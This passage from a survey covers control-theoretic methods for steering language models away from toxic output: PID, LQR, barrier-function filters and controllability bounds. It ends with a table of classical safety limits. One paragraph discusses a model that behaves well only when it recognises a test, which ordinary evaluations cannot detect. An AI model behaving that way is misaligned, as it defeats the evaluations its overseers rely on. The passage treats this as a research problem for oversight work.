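Here r(k) is the average error at layer k, and the sum runs over earlier layers. The second term removes errors that persist, and the third damps overshoot. With 1,000 prompts, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17 to 0.51 per cent on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80 to 0.72 per cent on Llama3-8B. The best earlier method reached 0.68 and 1.21 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues also prove a stability condition, but it concerns the average error over many prompts, so it gives no guarantee for any particular prompt.

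Skifstad and colleagues used the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the feedback half of an LQG controller. They approximate each layer by a linear formula, so the controller can allow for what later layers will do to its correction. The correction at each layer is

u = (β* − vᵀz) K v

where z is the current activation, v the steering direction, β* the desired strength in that direction and K a matrix calculated in advance. They also retested PID steering and Mean-AcT, the proportional method that it extends. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

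| Model | No steering | Mean-AcT | PID | LQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.64 | 3.52 | 0.12 |

In this retest, PID steering did not clearly improve on Mean-AcT, and neither helped on the Qwen model. LQR worked on all three models, but on Gemma it raised perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, from 8.95 to 12.26. In a separate test on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, LQR raised the share of truthful answers from 57 to 87 per cent but lowered the score on a general-knowledge exam from 82.8 to 75.4.

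The linear approximation is rough. Skifstad and colleagues measured how similarly each layer of Gemma responds to small changes across 50 inputs, looking only at the directions of strongest response. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers but only about 0.5 in the middle ones, even for prompts on the same subject. They derived a bound on the steering error that allows for this variation, and it held in their tests. However, they estimated its constants from sample runs, so it could fail on a prompt unlike the ones they sampled.

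Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, avoid linearity altogether and ask whether a user can control a model at all. They call a model *controllable* over a set of outcomes if some series of prompts leads to each outcome from every starting point. To estimate what is reachable from one starting point, they try random prompts. If there are N possible outcomes, they need at least

max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

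samples to find, with probability 1 − δ, every outcome that occurs at least a fraction p of the time. With ten outcomes, 104 samples are enough for 95 per cent confidence of finding all those that occur at least 5 per cent of the time. The formula works for any model, however complex. Cheng and colleagues found that language and image models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". But the guarantee covers only prompts like those in the sample, and it ignores outcomes rarer than p, which may include the most dangerous ones.

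Rodríguez Abella and colleagues use control barrier functions in two filters. One removes words likely to break a limit on toxicity, and the other adjusts a single token placed before the prompt. For the second filter, a theorem shows that under mild assumptions a toxicity classifier defines a valid barrier function for almost any choice of the model's weights. The theorem covers only the classifier's score, so text that the classifier wrongly rates as harmless can still get through. *BarrierSteer* (2026) and *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) also apply barrier methods to language models.

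Control theory also helps explain how transformers work. Their attention mechanism resembles a model of agents that gradually reach consensus, and the theory predicts that with enough layers all the tokens in a text will converge. When researchers tested this by repeatedly feeding the output of GPT-2 XL back through the network, an ordinary English sentence turned into "The" over and over after four passes. The tokens also converged when the weights were random, which suggests that the architecture causes the convergence. In normal use, a text goes through the layers only once for each new token, so the result describes a tendency rather than the model's usual behavior.

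### Which older limits carry over?

A limit that engineers derived for a linear control loop may not apply to a neural network at all, but one that follows from arithmetic on probabilities applies to any optimiser that meets its assumptions, whatever its internal design. Many older results include limits of both kinds.

Control theory's exact conditions for learning the parameters of a linear plant (the system being controlled) don't transfer to language models, but no learner of any kind can distinguish between two explanations that predict the same data. If a well-meaning model and one that behaves well only during tests would give identical answers in every test, more of the same tests can't show developers which one they have. They need tests that the model can't recognise as tests, or a different measurement.

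| Older result | What carries over to any optimiser | What depends on the setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimizer's curse | The highest of several unbiased estimates is too high on average, or at best exactly right | Growth as √(2 log N) needs independent, normally distributed errors |
| Satisficing | A plain threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes | Protection from extreme options needs a search that doesn't start with the highest scores |
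| Ceiling on probabilities (CVaR, quantilizers) | If no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier, neither does the expected harm grow more than 1/q-fold | Over many separate choices, the same factor holds only if the harms add up |
| Maximin planning | Exact planning for arbitrary uncertainty sets is NP-hard | Fast methods assume that errors in different states are independent |
| Turn-off | An agent gets no data from actions that no one takes | The formula for how slowly it learns needs a linear plant and normal noise |
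| Bode's integral | Nothing directly | The trade-off between frequencies needs a linear feedback loop |
| Doyle's counterexample | The best policy for a model need not tolerate errors in the model | The size of the margin is specific to the plant |
| Uncertainty budget | A reserve for every error at its worst is enough however the errors are related | A smaller reserve is safe only if the errors are largely independent |
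| Supervisors and shields | No filter can prevent a disaster that the environment can force whatever the agent does | Calculating the safe region needs a model with few enough states |
| Inferring rewards from behaviour | Many rewards can explain the same behaviour | Recovering the reward needs a correct model of how people choose and evidence from a different setting |
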